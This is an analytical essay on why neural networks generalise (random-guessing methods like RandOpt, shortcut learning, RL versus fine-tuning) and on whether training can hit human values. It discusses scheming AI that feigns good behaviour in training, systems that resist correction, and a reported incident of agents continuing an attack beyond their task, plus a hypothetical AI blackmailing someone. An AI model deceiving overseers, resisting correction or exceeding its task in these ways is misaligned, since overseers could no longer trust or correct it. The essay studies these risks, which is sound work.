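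Direct sampling is possible for tiny problems. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, drew all of a network's weights at random until a draw classified every training image correctly. If each image has a 50% chance of being classified correctly, 16 images take about 65,000 draws on average and 32 take about 4 billion. Networks found this way did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent to a similar loss, so gradient descent can't be the reason the guessed networks generalised.

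In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) separated the effects of the training algorithm and the architecture more carefully. Making networks wider improved the results of gradient descent on new data but not those of random guessing, so the training algorithm must have contributed something. Making networks deeper hurt both methods about equally, which suggests that the architecture was responsible. Volume therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of why small networks generalise. Nobody can find a working language model by random guessing, so the evidence for large models is indirect.

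Ordinary networks have solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) cites work that found such solutions in very narrow basins of the loss landscape, but only by deliberately training networks to do badly on the test set. The odds of an outcome therefore depend on how one weights the possibilities, and this also matters for arguments that count the goals an AI system could have.

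### When the simplest solution is a shortcut

A bias towards simple functions helps only if the wanted function is simpler for the network than the alternatives. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so a network could use either half to predict the label. The networks relied entirely on the digit. When the researchers randomised the digits, accuracy fell to chance, even though the photographs still matched the labels.

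Language models learn shortcuts too, and random details of training can determine which ones. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the last layer. On ordinary test questions, they all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

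Juneja and colleagues examined the loss landscape around these copies and found two clusters. Loss stayed low along straight lines between models in the same cluster but rose along lines between the clusters. Models in the smaller cluster mostly checked whether the two sentences shared the same words, while those in the larger one used grammatical structure, though often through a different shortcut. In a similar experiment with pairs of questions, models near the edge of the shortcut cluster sometimes left it as training continued, but those near its centre became more firmly settled. A curved low-loss path might still connect the clusters, but gradient descent didn't find one.

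A model's cluster was a good predictor of whether it used the word-overlap shortcut, but the width of its loss basin was not. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) describes a related pattern in which models that respond differently to a misleading cue tend to have a loss barrier on the straight line between their weights.

### Neural Thickets

In March 2026, Gan and Isola reported in *Neural Thickets* that random guessing works surprisingly well when it starts from a large pretrained language model. In 2001, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sepp Hochreiter and Yoshua Bengio had written that random guessing "cannot be viewed as a reasonable learning algorithm".

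They measured what they call solution density, the probability that a small random change to a model's parameters improves its score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

Here θ is the list of pretrained parameters, s is the score on some task, and ε is a list of random numbers, one per parameter, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001. Density is therefore a share of outcomes only among models whose parameters are close to θ.

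Gan and Isola tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For each size, they tried 500 random changes and counted how many produced a model that did at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share rose from 0 percent for the smallest model to 64 percent for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8 to 60 percent.

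These shares count ties and lucky scores as successes. If random changes made no difference to a model, about half of them would still match or beat its original score by chance. Much of the rise could therefore come from larger models being harder to damage. Density also rose with size when Gan and Isola required a gain of 5 percent, which is better evidence that real improvements become more common.

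The improved models were mostly specialists. Gan and Isola tested 500 random changes on seven tasks, including programming, story writing and chemistry, and found that changes that helped with one task often hurt performance on another. This specialisation increased with model size.

The training method RandOpt makes up to 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model, tests each on 200 examples and keeps the best 50. Those 50 then vote on the answer to each new question. With a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 58.8 to 76.4 percent. With the same training computation, RandOpt matched or beat standard reinforcement learning in most of the reported comparisons.

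Those comparisons gave RandOpt an advantage, because it voted among 50 answers while the reinforcement-learning models gave only one. Voting helped the other methods too. Some of RandOpt's gain was also superficial, because it came from fixing the format of answers. With a 3-billion-parameter model, RandOpt's vote was correct on 86.7 percent of GSM8K questions. That included 19.0 percent of all questions where the original model had found the right answer but put it in the wrong format, and 12.3 percent where it had got the answer wrong.

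RandOpt achieved almost nothing with networks that had not been pretrained, and it failed with a very small pretrained model. In a toy version, Gan and Isola trained networks to continue simple curves. Useful variants appeared near a network's weights only after it had been pretrained on several kinds of curve. So random guessing succeeds here because gradient descent has already done most of the search.

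### Random biases on a frozen model

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (October 2026) reproduced the gains, then obtained similar ones without changing any of the model's parameters. A language model derives its probabilities for the next word fragment from scores called logits, and they added a random number to each fragment's score. Each member of the ensemble had its own set of random numbers, which stayed the same for every word of every answer. In the model described next, a typical positive number raised a fragment's probability about sevenfold relative to a fragment whose score was unchanged. As in RandOpt, they then tested every candidate, kept the best 50 and took a vote among their answers.

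The table shows results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Method | Candidates tried | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, one answer | – | 63.3% |
| Random changes to the parameters | 1,000 | 74.7% |
| Random changes to the parameters | 5,000 | 80.7% |
| Random biases on the outputs | 1,000 | 81.3% |
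| Ordinary random sampling and a vote, no selection | – | 77.7% |

Biases did better than parameter changes with 1,000 candidates each, but most of the difference disappeared when parameter changes got 5,000. Dufour and colleagues ran a stricter comparison with Gan and Isola's own code and 5,000 candidates for both methods. The methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 model-task combinations, and each was better on three of the other six.

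Much of the gain comes from voting. If a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and each wrong answer at most 10 percent of the time, the most common of 50 independent answers is right more than 99 percent of the time. Selection adds more when the model is weak. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at most 34.3 percent with sampling and voting alone, and 37.4 percent when Dufour and colleagues changed its parameters and kept the best versions.

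The best single model is less impressive. On Countdown, it beat the original by 11 points on the 200 examples used to select it, but by only 2.4 points on new ones. This is another example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Luck can produce a gap of that size. If 2,000 equally good models each had an independent 67 percent chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, the best would score about 11 points above the average. This calculation somewhat exaggerates the role of luck, because models with similar parameters tend to get the same questions right.

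Dufour and colleagues also found that the selected changes were no more alike in direction than random changes. In image classifiers, random changes to the main network improved accuracy on the hardest groups of images by at most 1 point, whereas biases on the outputs improved it by 5 to 6 points.

RandOpt's gains therefore don't require a dense neighbourhood of experts, but such experts may still exist, as Dufour and colleagues accept. Their largest language models had 7 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola found the highest densities at 32 billion. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (2026) provides some evidence that the choice of parameter changes matters. It scaled the random changes to suit each part of the network and did better on GSM8K with 25 candidates than the original method did with 300, but most of the gain came from how the correct answers were distributed in the vote.

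### How the starting point decides the result

Pretraining strongly influences which solution later training finds. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network are much more likely to have low loss along the straight line between their weights than models trained separately. The BERT clusters are an exception, so a shared starting point narrows the possible outcomes but doesn't fully determine which one training reaches.

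The method of post-training affects how far a model moves from its starting point. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy given answers. When both methods reached the same skill on a new task, reinforcement learning had damaged the model's old abilities less. The damage depended mainly on the KL divergence between the new model and the original, measured on the new task.

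Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, B and C, and the original model gives B 30 percent of the time, C 10 percent and a wrong answer otherwise. The closest model that is always right gives B and C in the same three-to-one ratio, and its divergence from the original is 0.92. A model that copies examples containing only C is also always right, but its divergence is 2.30. Reinforcement learning tends to end closer to the original because it learns from answers the model already produces. Supervised training can do the same with suitable examples. In a small experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues chose the labels that required the least change, and the network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

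If reinforcement learning mostly reweights existing answers, it may add no abilities that the original model lacks. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was right. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models solved more when k was large. An original model with a 1 percent chance on each attempt solves a problem 92 percent of the time in 256 attempts. If training reduces that chance to zero while improving other answers, the trained model can no longer solve the problem.

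Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can go beyond what repeated sampling finds in practice. The original model may still have had some chance of solving those problems, since almost any answer could appear with enough attempts.

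For a search, how likely a correct answer is matters more than whether it is possible at all. If a correct answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and training samples 16 answers per round, a success will occur only about once in 600 rounds. The other rounds produce no reward, so they give training no gradient to follow. But practice on easier problems may raise the probability to 1 in 100, and a success then occurs about once in seven rounds. Reinforcement learning may therefore reach answers that are extremely rare at the start, if practice on easier problems makes them more likely.

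With the right starting point, training can improve a model even when the reward is useless. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a Qwen model random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to improve models from other families. Gan and Isola suggest that if most directions around a pretrained model improve its score, even a wrong direction may help.

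### A rare function or one chosen in advance

In the seven-switch example, only 1 in 220 billion of the functions that fit the training data also get at least 90 percent of the unseen settings right. Finding one takes about 38 bits of selection beyond what the training examples provide. The network was already biased toward simple rules, and a simple rule had produced the data, so nobody had to supply those bits.

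Suppose coin tosses determine the right answers for the 64 unseen settings. The resulting function is no rarer than the others that fit the training data. But the examples contain no information about the tosses, as in the no free lunch theorem, so any training method has an average chance of 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 in 10²⁰, of finding it.

Training can still find a function that someone has chosen in advance if the data distinguish it from the alternatives. Safran and Shamir's networks had to imitate one particular function, and with two extra neurons every run succeeded. The loss compared each network with the target function over all possible inputs, so any other function would have had a higher loss. In the digit experiment, someone might have wanted the networks to recognise cars and trucks, but the digit shortcut fit the training images equally well and was easier to learn.

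## Are human values a small target?

The case for expecting AI training to miss human values has three premises:

- Acceptable values are a tiny share of the values that an AI system could have.
- Training doesn't aim precisely enough to make up for this.
- Values that narrowly miss are unacceptable too.

If all three claims are true, training will probably produce a system with unacceptable values. The claim about near misses helps determine how small the target is, because any tolerable near miss is part of the target.

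Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) is the best-known source for that claim. It argues that a future without detailed inheritance from human values "will contain almost nothing of worth". Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly every human value but lacks boredom, so it might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A second mind wants to feel that it has helped a friend or made a discovery, but doesn't care whether it has. A third, which Yudkowsky isn't sure is possible, makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. The essay claims that several such omissions would each ruin the future, but not that every omission would.

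Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind would not correct a mistake in its values, because it would judge any change by the values it already has, and those give it no reason to change. A mind can also be intelligent without getting bored. An efficient searcher tries alternatives for as long as doing so is worthwhile, then sticks with the best one it has found.

Yudkowsky and Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book. *IABIED Book Review* (2026) describes their story about intelligent birds that care whether a nest holds a prime number of stones, much as people care about murder. Human values might be just as much an accident of history. The book calls the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. The review explains this confidence by comparison with a lottery, where you can safely predict that your ticket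 will lose without knowing the winning number. The comparison holds only if training picks values almost as blindly as a lottery picks numbers, which the claim about poor aim has to establish.

### What counts as human values

"Human values" can mean several things, and the argument looks different for each.

| Meaning | Do people share them? | Are they a small target? | Would losing them be a catastrophe? |
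| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What individuals want for themselves and their families | Mostly not | Yes, for any one person | For that person |
| Rules for living together, such as bans on murder and theft | Largely | Probably not | Yes |
| Customs, tastes and traditions | Within a culture | Perhaps | Probably not, since they change all the time |
| What people would endorse after long reflection | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly |

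Critics object that the argument shifts between these meanings. Bans on murder and theft are essential, but many different societies could arrive at them, so they don't look like a tiny target. One person's wishes are very specific, but they aren't essential, since other people live without sharing them.

Defenders of the small-target view can reply that a rule against murder also has to specify whom it protects. People forbid murder and still kill animals for food, and AI systems might respect one another's lives and property without doing the same for people. The target is then a rule against murder that covers humans, which is smaller than a rule against murder that could cover any group. It still isn't as arbitrary as a fondness for paperclips, since many people care about animals and hardly anyone cares about the number of paperclips.

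The argument is strongest if "human values" means what people would endorse on reflection. Yudkowsky's essay uses the term "metamorals" for, roughly, the standards people use to revise their morals. But nobody knows how much people would agree after reflection.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that human values are not a single, fixed target. People's values conflict and change over time, and widespread use of AI may itself change them. Großmann concludes that alignment is ill-defined, but disagreement can make the target either larger or smaller, depending on whether an outcome needs everyone's approval or only one person's. If ten people each find 10 percent of outcomes acceptable, independently of one another, only 1 outcome in 10 billion is acceptable to all ten, while 65 percent are acceptable to at least one. Real people agree far more than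 this, but the size of the target still depends on how many of them must approve. Some philosophers propose choosing principles for AI through a fair process instead of looking for the correct values. Großmann finds this more plausible but notes that somebody then has to decide what makes the process fair.

### Long and short descriptions

Nobody has written a complete description of human values, and probably nobody can. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of buying a product. You might consider its price, safety, durability, beauty and effect on the environment, and you could keep adding criteria. Even if you stopped at 24, you couldn't say exactly how a product scores on each or how much each should count. People also rely on many values without being aware of them.

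A description can be much shorter if the reader has the right background. The rules of chess fill several pages, but a chess player needs only the word "chess". Computer scientists write K(V) for the length of the shortest program that produces V, and K(V | T) for its length when the program has access to T. If V is human values and T is most of the text people have published, K(V | T) could be far smaller than K(V).

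Suppose a pretrained language model represents a million concepts, and one of them is "what people would endorse on reflection". Picking out that concept takes about 20 bits, which a few thousand comparisons between answers could in principle supply. Real networks don't store their concepts in a numbered list, so this example shows only how much a good starting point could reduce the information needed to specify the target.

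The comparisons must also distinguish the intended concept from similar ones, and they can't distinguish two concepts that always favour the same answers. "What people would endorse on reflection" and "what a rater will approve" agree on most training examples, and where they disagree, the rater's choice favours the second, which is the wrong target. So even if a target takes few bits to specify because its description is short, the training data may not specify it.

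AI researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives some reason to expect an AI system to learn the right concept. According to the hypothesis, many kinds of learner arrive at the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. People and neural networks both learn "tree", for example, because the concept sums up a lot of useful information about a large collection of cells.

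Values are a harder case than trees. A visiting alien would have some use for the concept of a tree whatever its goals, but might have none for the concept of kindness. A language model does have a use for it, because the concept helps predict what people write. We don't know how closely the model's concept matches ours. Two concepts can agree on familiar cases and still differ, as they did for the classifiers that mistook apples for toasters.

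### Aim and range

The philosopher Will MacAskill objected to the narrow-target argument in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He pointed out that most directions in which you can fire a gun miss the target, but you can infer little from this about your chances of hitting it if you aim.

A round target one metre wide and 100 metres away takes up about 1 in 160,000 of all directions. If shots are centred on it and scatter with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres both horizontally and vertically, 96 percent hit, because the target's size matters only relative to the scatter.

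One reply extends the metaphor by putting the target beyond the Moon and giving MacAskill a musket. You can be confident that he will miss, however well he aims, because the ball will fall back to Earth.

The reply considers two ways to give an AI system human values. Developers could write the values into the system, which nobody knows how to do, or they could make the system want to work out what people value and act on it. The second requires a training signal that reliably produces this motive, and the reply argues that AI companies don't have one. Imitating human behaviour isn't enough, because behaviour results from a mix of inconsistent drives, which the system would have to untangle instead of copying their effects.

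The reply also explains why success at making AI capable might not carry over to values. Nearly every training task rewards competence, so many different kinds of training lead to it, but training doesn't reward kindness and humour as widely. According to the reply, a company that divided its efforts equally between intelligence and goodness would probably make much faster progress on intelligence.

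The musket metaphor assumes that the target is far away, without showing it. If pretraining has already produced a usable concept of human values, the target may be well within range, and what matters is again the scatter. How much scatter training can tolerate depends on whether its errors are related. If values had 100 separate parts and training had an independent 99 percent chance of getting each one right, it would get all of them right only 37 percent of the time. If a single learned concept determined all 100 parts, the chance could be close to 99 percent. Yudkowsky's essay treats values as many parts that can fail separately, whereas the hope that values have a short description depends on the parts being learned together.

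### Counting goals

A counting argument concludes that an acceptable outcome is unlikely because only a small share of possible outcomes are acceptable. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such arguments about AI to those of creationists, who calculate that working proteins are too rare for evolution to find. The comparison is fair for arguments that rely on the count alone. It doesn't answer the claim that training is poorly aimed at human values, because evolution never had to produce a protein chosen in advance.

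Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticize a more specific version of this argument. It concerns scheming, a risk the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had examined, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. According to the argument, a scheming system could have almost any goal and still earn a high reward, whereas an honest one needs a fairly specific goal. So there are "more" schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

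Belrose and Pope reply with a parody that applies the same reasoning to functions instead of goals. It wrongly predicts that trained networks will almost always fail on new data. One network trained on 992 sums of four-digit numbers learned to add other numbers too, although almost none of the functions that fit those sums would do so.

They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that you should treat possibilities as equally likely if you have no reason to favour any. The rule gives different answers depending on how you divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

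| How to choose the chord | Chance that it is longer |
| --- | --- |
| Pick its two endpoints at random on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random radius, then a random point on it as the chord's midpoint | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

Each method treats something different as equally likely, so a "random" chord, like a "random" goal, has no definite meaning until somebody describes how it is chosen.

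Several people replied that the parody does not refute a better version of the argument, which counts programs or parameter settings instead of functions. More programs or settings produce a given simple function than a given complex one, so this count correctly predicts that simple patterns will extend to new data. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, concludes that counting and simplicity arguments are two forms of the same argument.

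Byrnes then applies the better count to goals. A specification that ends "the goal is helpfulness" is longer than one that ends "the goal is" and takes whatever bits come next, and very few of the possible continuations specify helpfulness. The training data can't exclude the others, because a system that understands its situation could give the right answers while pursuing nearly any goal. The argument depends mostly on this last step, and Byrnes accepts that if such scheming were ruled out for other reasons, counting would provide negligible evidence.

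Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate part that stores its goal and could store any other goal instead. They argue that keeping goals separate from skills is inefficient, and that training tends to produce many habits that depend on the situation. On their view, a goal is only a convenient description of behaviour. Their example is a frog that snaps at both flies and small black dots. There may be no fact about which it is after, and the frog eats well regardless. But jewel beetles court beer bottles, which shows that such behaviour can fail when a lookalike triggers it. Developers therefore have to care about unfamiliar situations whether or not a network's goal is a separate part of it.

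Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their parody doesn't justify such a low figure, because refuting one argument for scheming doesn't make scheming unlikely. They also offer some direct evidence against scheming, though only in outline. For example, networks tend to learn functions that change gradually with their inputs, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly on a subtle cue.

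A commenter under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argues that nearly any reasonable way of describing possible AI systems makes friendly ones rare, unless it includes specific information that favours them. The post's author replies that, among all the DNA sequences that could build a creature at least as clever as a mouse, the share that also give it legs may be vanishingly small, but evolution produces legs easily. The initial count also seems to matter little in the commenter's own estimate, which uses invented numbers. The commenter starts with a chance of 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ that a random superintelligent network is friendly, then raises it to about 20 percent for pretraining and perhaps 50 percent for post-training, so almost the whole estimate comes from beliefs about training.

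### Small differences in values

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that a range of values would be acceptable, rather than one exact set. People's values differ, and even one person might reach different conclusions after reflecting in different circumstances. If an AI system's values fell within the range of human variation, putting it in charge of the future would be no worse, on average, than putting some other person in charge. On this view, alignment doesn't have to be perfect, and the remaining question is how close to human values an AI system's values need to be.

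Grace also distinguishes omitting a value from getting it slightly wrong. A face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but a network trained on photographs of faces almost never leaves out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, much as someone writing a list of human values might forget boredom.

A small model shows how much this distinction matters. Suppose four things are equally important, each has diminishing returns, and a system divides a fixed budget among them. If xᵢ is the share of the budget that goes to item i and wᵢ its true importance, the total value is

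U = Σ wᵢ ln xᵢ.

The best division gives each item a share equal to its importance, in this case a quarter. If the system uses the wrong weights vᵢ, the loss is Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/vᵢ), which is again the KL divergence. The table shows the loss when the system gives one item too little weight and divides the rest equally among the others. Each loss is expressed as the share of the whole budget that would have to be destroyed to do equal harm.

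| Weight on one of four equal values | Equivalent loss of resources |
| --- | --- |
| 25% (correct) | 0% |
| 20% | 0.7% |
| 12.5% | 5.6% |
| 2.5% | 32% |
| 0.25% | 61% |
| 0% | 100% |

Yudkowsky's examples belong in the last row, and Grace expects training to produce errors more like those near the top. In this model, both are right about their own cases. But the model assumes that the system has the right four categories and errs only in their weights. If the system has learned to value smiles instead of happiness, it gives happiness a weight of zero.

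Critics of Grace's view think that powerful optimisation magnifies small differences in values. AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values* compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. People in the two groups often have similar backgrounds and ways of thinking. But with complete control of the future, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

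Whether optimisation magnifies a difference depends on where the difference lies. Suppose a system's valuation V is within ε of the true valuation U for every possible outcome. If the system picks the outcome x that it rates highest, and y is the truly best outcome, then

U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε.

If a system rates outcomes from 0 to 100 and is never off by more than 1 point, the outcome it chooses will be at most 2 points worse than the best one available, however powerful the system is. The two kinds of utilitarian don't meet this condition because, although they agree in most everyday situations, they disagree enormously about an empty universe.

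Training can show that the two valuations agree only on the cases sampled, and a powerful optimiser may find other cases where they disagree, as happened with the over-optimised reward models. This also weakens the comparison with faces. Generating a typical face is different from searching for the image that gets the highest face score from a network, which might not look like a face at all.

Grace also replies that useful systems may not optimise so hard. A system could tidy a house or help run a company by following a large set of learned responses, without looking for strange new ways to achieve its aim. Customers who find that a harder optimiser causes damage have a reason to prefer the milder one, though Grace recognises that this would protect customers better than it would protect everyone else. Grace makes an exception for scheming. A system that only pretends to share the values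 in its training could have values arbitrarily far from them, so the argument about small errors would not apply to it.

### Knowing values and acting on them

A system may represent human values accurately but give them no weight in its decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point when they argue that a system can predict what kind people do without being kind. Post-training can try to connect this knowledge to behaviour, but a system with different goals could also use it to give the answers testers want, which makes tests harder to interpret. Good answers to moral questions are therefore strong evidence that a model knows what people approve of, but weaker evidence about what it would do if approval no longer mattered.

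### Values as attractors

Learning systems might tend toward acceptable values regardless of how precisely developers aim, possibly because cooperation favors such values. A society that cared only about making paperclips and another that cared only about making staples might both forbid theft, because theft would disrupt production. But such rules depend on how much the parties need one another. They give a system little reason to respect people who can neither help nor hinder it, and they wouldn't make it care about anyone's happiness.

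Reflection might also lead different minds to similar conclusions. Arguments sometimes change people's moral views in ways their former selves would have accepted. If many kinds of mind converged like this, human values would have a short description, something like "what evolved social beings conclude after long reflection", even if working out the conclusion took enormous computation. However, the evidence comes entirely from humans, who share a biology and much of their culture. Reflection may settle some moral questions while the answers to others still depend on a mind's starting values.

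Heylighen argues that because organisms have to keep themselves alive, natural selection gave them internal drives that stand in for it. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Language models, on this account, have no such drives. Users and developers select them for usefulness, so Heylighen sees no reason for them to want power. They also learn values along with facts, because most authors write things that their readers will find acceptable. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly express disapproval.

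The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. Heylighen concludes that the thesis doesn't apply to language models. Heylighen has a good point about what training on human text makes likely, but the thesis is about what is possible, so both can be true. Models trained on human text also learn to continue threats.

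A system doesn't need a survival instinct to seek power, either. Money and continued operation may help it achieve a user's goal. Heylighen objects that no real system could work out all the consequences of its actions, since even chess has, by his estimate, about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves. But chess programs beat the best human players while examining only a tiny fraction of them, so a system can plan effectively without working out every consequence.

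Heylighen accepts that a helpful system might take unethical steps, such as blackmailing a user's boss to save the user's job, and proposes better safeguards against them. Großmann describes an incident that shows this kind of problem is real. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their intended task but continued anyway. One said it did so because the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing the same.

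So selection by users is a real attractor, but it draws AI systems towards pleasing people, which Heylighen himself warns can make them sycophantic. How close a system that pleases users comes to being a good one depends on how well they can judge what they get.

### Deference as a larger target

Developers could also aim for a system that lets people correct it, a property researchers call corrigibility. Such a system wouldn't need a full set of human values at the start, because people could notice that its values left out boredom and retrain it.

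Correction could make the target much larger. Suppose a system's values start 8 units away from acceptable ones, and each round of correction halves the error but introduces 1 new unit. The error falls to 5, then 3.5, then 2.75, and approaches 2. If a system resists correction only when its error is above 10, every system that starts within 10 units ends up near 2, much as every population in the basin of a single peak can climb to it. Without correction, developers would have to get within 2 units at the first attempt to do as well. If values can vary in ten independent directions, the region within 10 units is 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, times as large as the region within 2.

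The benefit depends on the system continuing to accept correction, and many goals give it a reason not to. A system with the goal of making paperclips will make fewer if people change that goal. Training would therefore have to instil deference strongly enough to outweigh the system's other aims, including any acquired by accident. Deference may not be simple to specify, because the system has to identify who is allowed to correct it and distinguish informing those people from manipulating them.

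One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that neither human values nor deference follows naturally from what is known about how networks learn. Another replies that the same is true of speech synthesis and helpful assistants, yet developers have trained networks for both. That is a fair reply to a general objection about rare outcomes. But developers can check whether synthetic speech sounds right, whereas deference matters most when a system could successfully resist, and nobody can safely test many of those cases.

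Deference also leaves the choice of values to whoever gives the corrections, and they may be mistaken or malicious. And if Großmann is right that using AI can change what people value, a system could accept every correction while gradually influencing which corrections people want to make.

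## What human evolution says about training for values

Yudkowsky and Soares's best-known evidence that training doesn't reliably produce the intended values comes from human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet it produced people who mostly don't care how many copies of their genes they leave.

Biologists measure how well an individual spreads its genes by its inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies it passes on through its own offspring and those it helps its relatives pass on. Human ancestors who liked sweet food ate more ripe fruit, which supplied scarce energy, and those who enjoyed sex had more children. Selection therefore spread both tastes, although nobody knew about genes. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, gives the example of squirrels, which had to survive winters long before they could have planned for them.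 Selection therefore favoured squirrels with an urge to hoard nuts.

People can now satisfy such tastes without the effects that once made them useful. Sucralose is about 600 times as sweet as sugar and supplies almost no energy, and contraception separates sex from having children. People who understand how genes spread still use both. Yudkowsky's early essay *Thou Art Godshatter* imagines creatures that care only about fitness. They would eat only because food helps them reproduce, and they wouldn't bother with sex that involved birth control. A man like that would also donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, since some donors have hundreds of children with little effort, but very few men do this.

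*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* gives a clearer test of what people value. Suppose someone offers to kill you and turn your atoms into a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Anyone who cared only about fitness would accept at once.

### From contraception to AI

In the chapter *You Don't Get What You Train For*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training an AI system to be helpful will give it various drives that happened to go with helpful behaviour during training. They argue that once the system has far more options, it will satisfy those drives in ways its developers didn't foresee and wouldn't want.

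Jeremy Gillen, who defends the book, thinks critics expect too much of the comparison with evolution. On Gillen's reading, it shows only that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. To conclude that training will end in disaster, the argument needs further premises:

- Developers will have trouble spotting some of the complications.
- They will have trouble correcting some of them.
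- Some will appear only after a system has thought and learned a great deal, has revised its own aims, or has built other AI systems.

One critic replied that few readers would understand the comparison so narrowly, and that the book says too little about what happens when developers inspect their results and adjust. I think Gillen's version is the better argument, but human evolution can't support the first two premises, because nobody was inspecting early humans for unwanted drives or trying to correct them.

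### Whether selection had a goal

Kaj Sotala objects to the claim that selection "optimised humans for fitness". Suppose a breeder has 100 moths and prefers light-coloured ones. One gene affecting their colour has a light and a dark version, and 60 percent of the copies are light. The breeder mates all 36 moths that have two light copies, 36 of the 48 that have one of each, and 8 of the 16 that have two dark copies. If each chosen moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, each original light copy leaves 45 copies on average and each dark one leaves 32.5, so the light version's share rises to 67.5 percent.

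The two versions have fitnesses of 45 and 32.5. These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favoured light moths, but the breeder was selecting for colour, not fitness. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

In nature, the traits that selection favours also keep changing. Some bacteria make a toxin along with an antidote that protects them from it. Once they have killed off their unprotected competitors, the toxin is a waste of energy, so selection favours bacteria that make only the antidote. When the toxin has disappeared, the antidote is wasteful too. Eventually no bacteria are protected, and selection again favours those that make both.

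Sotala concludes that people still mostly want what selection shaped their ancestors to want, including sex, living children, status and good stories. Contraception isn't a complete break from the past, because some foraging peoples limited their families by infanticide or neglect. In a 2022 poll that Sotala cites, only 22 percent of people neither had nor wanted children. An AI system that developers trained consistently for one thing might therefore keep its values more reliably than people, whose ancestors faced selection for many competing things.

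Critics reply that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception because it comes after a demanding and dangerous pregnancy. They also point out that old drives can produce new behaviour. People have always feared death and cared about their families, but they eradicated smallpox only in the twentieth century. An observer who saw only their behaviour might think they had suddenly acquired a new drive. Sotala answers that people in ancient times would have understood the motive. That's reassuring about AI only if training produces good motives in the first place.

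*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* agrees that evolution can't want anything, but argues that this isn't reassuring, because a powerful AI system might likewise regard human wishes as too incoherent to count as goals, and might not care about them even if they did.

Sotala's point about fitness also applies to some AI training. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the update rule is

θ → θ + ηR∇ln π,

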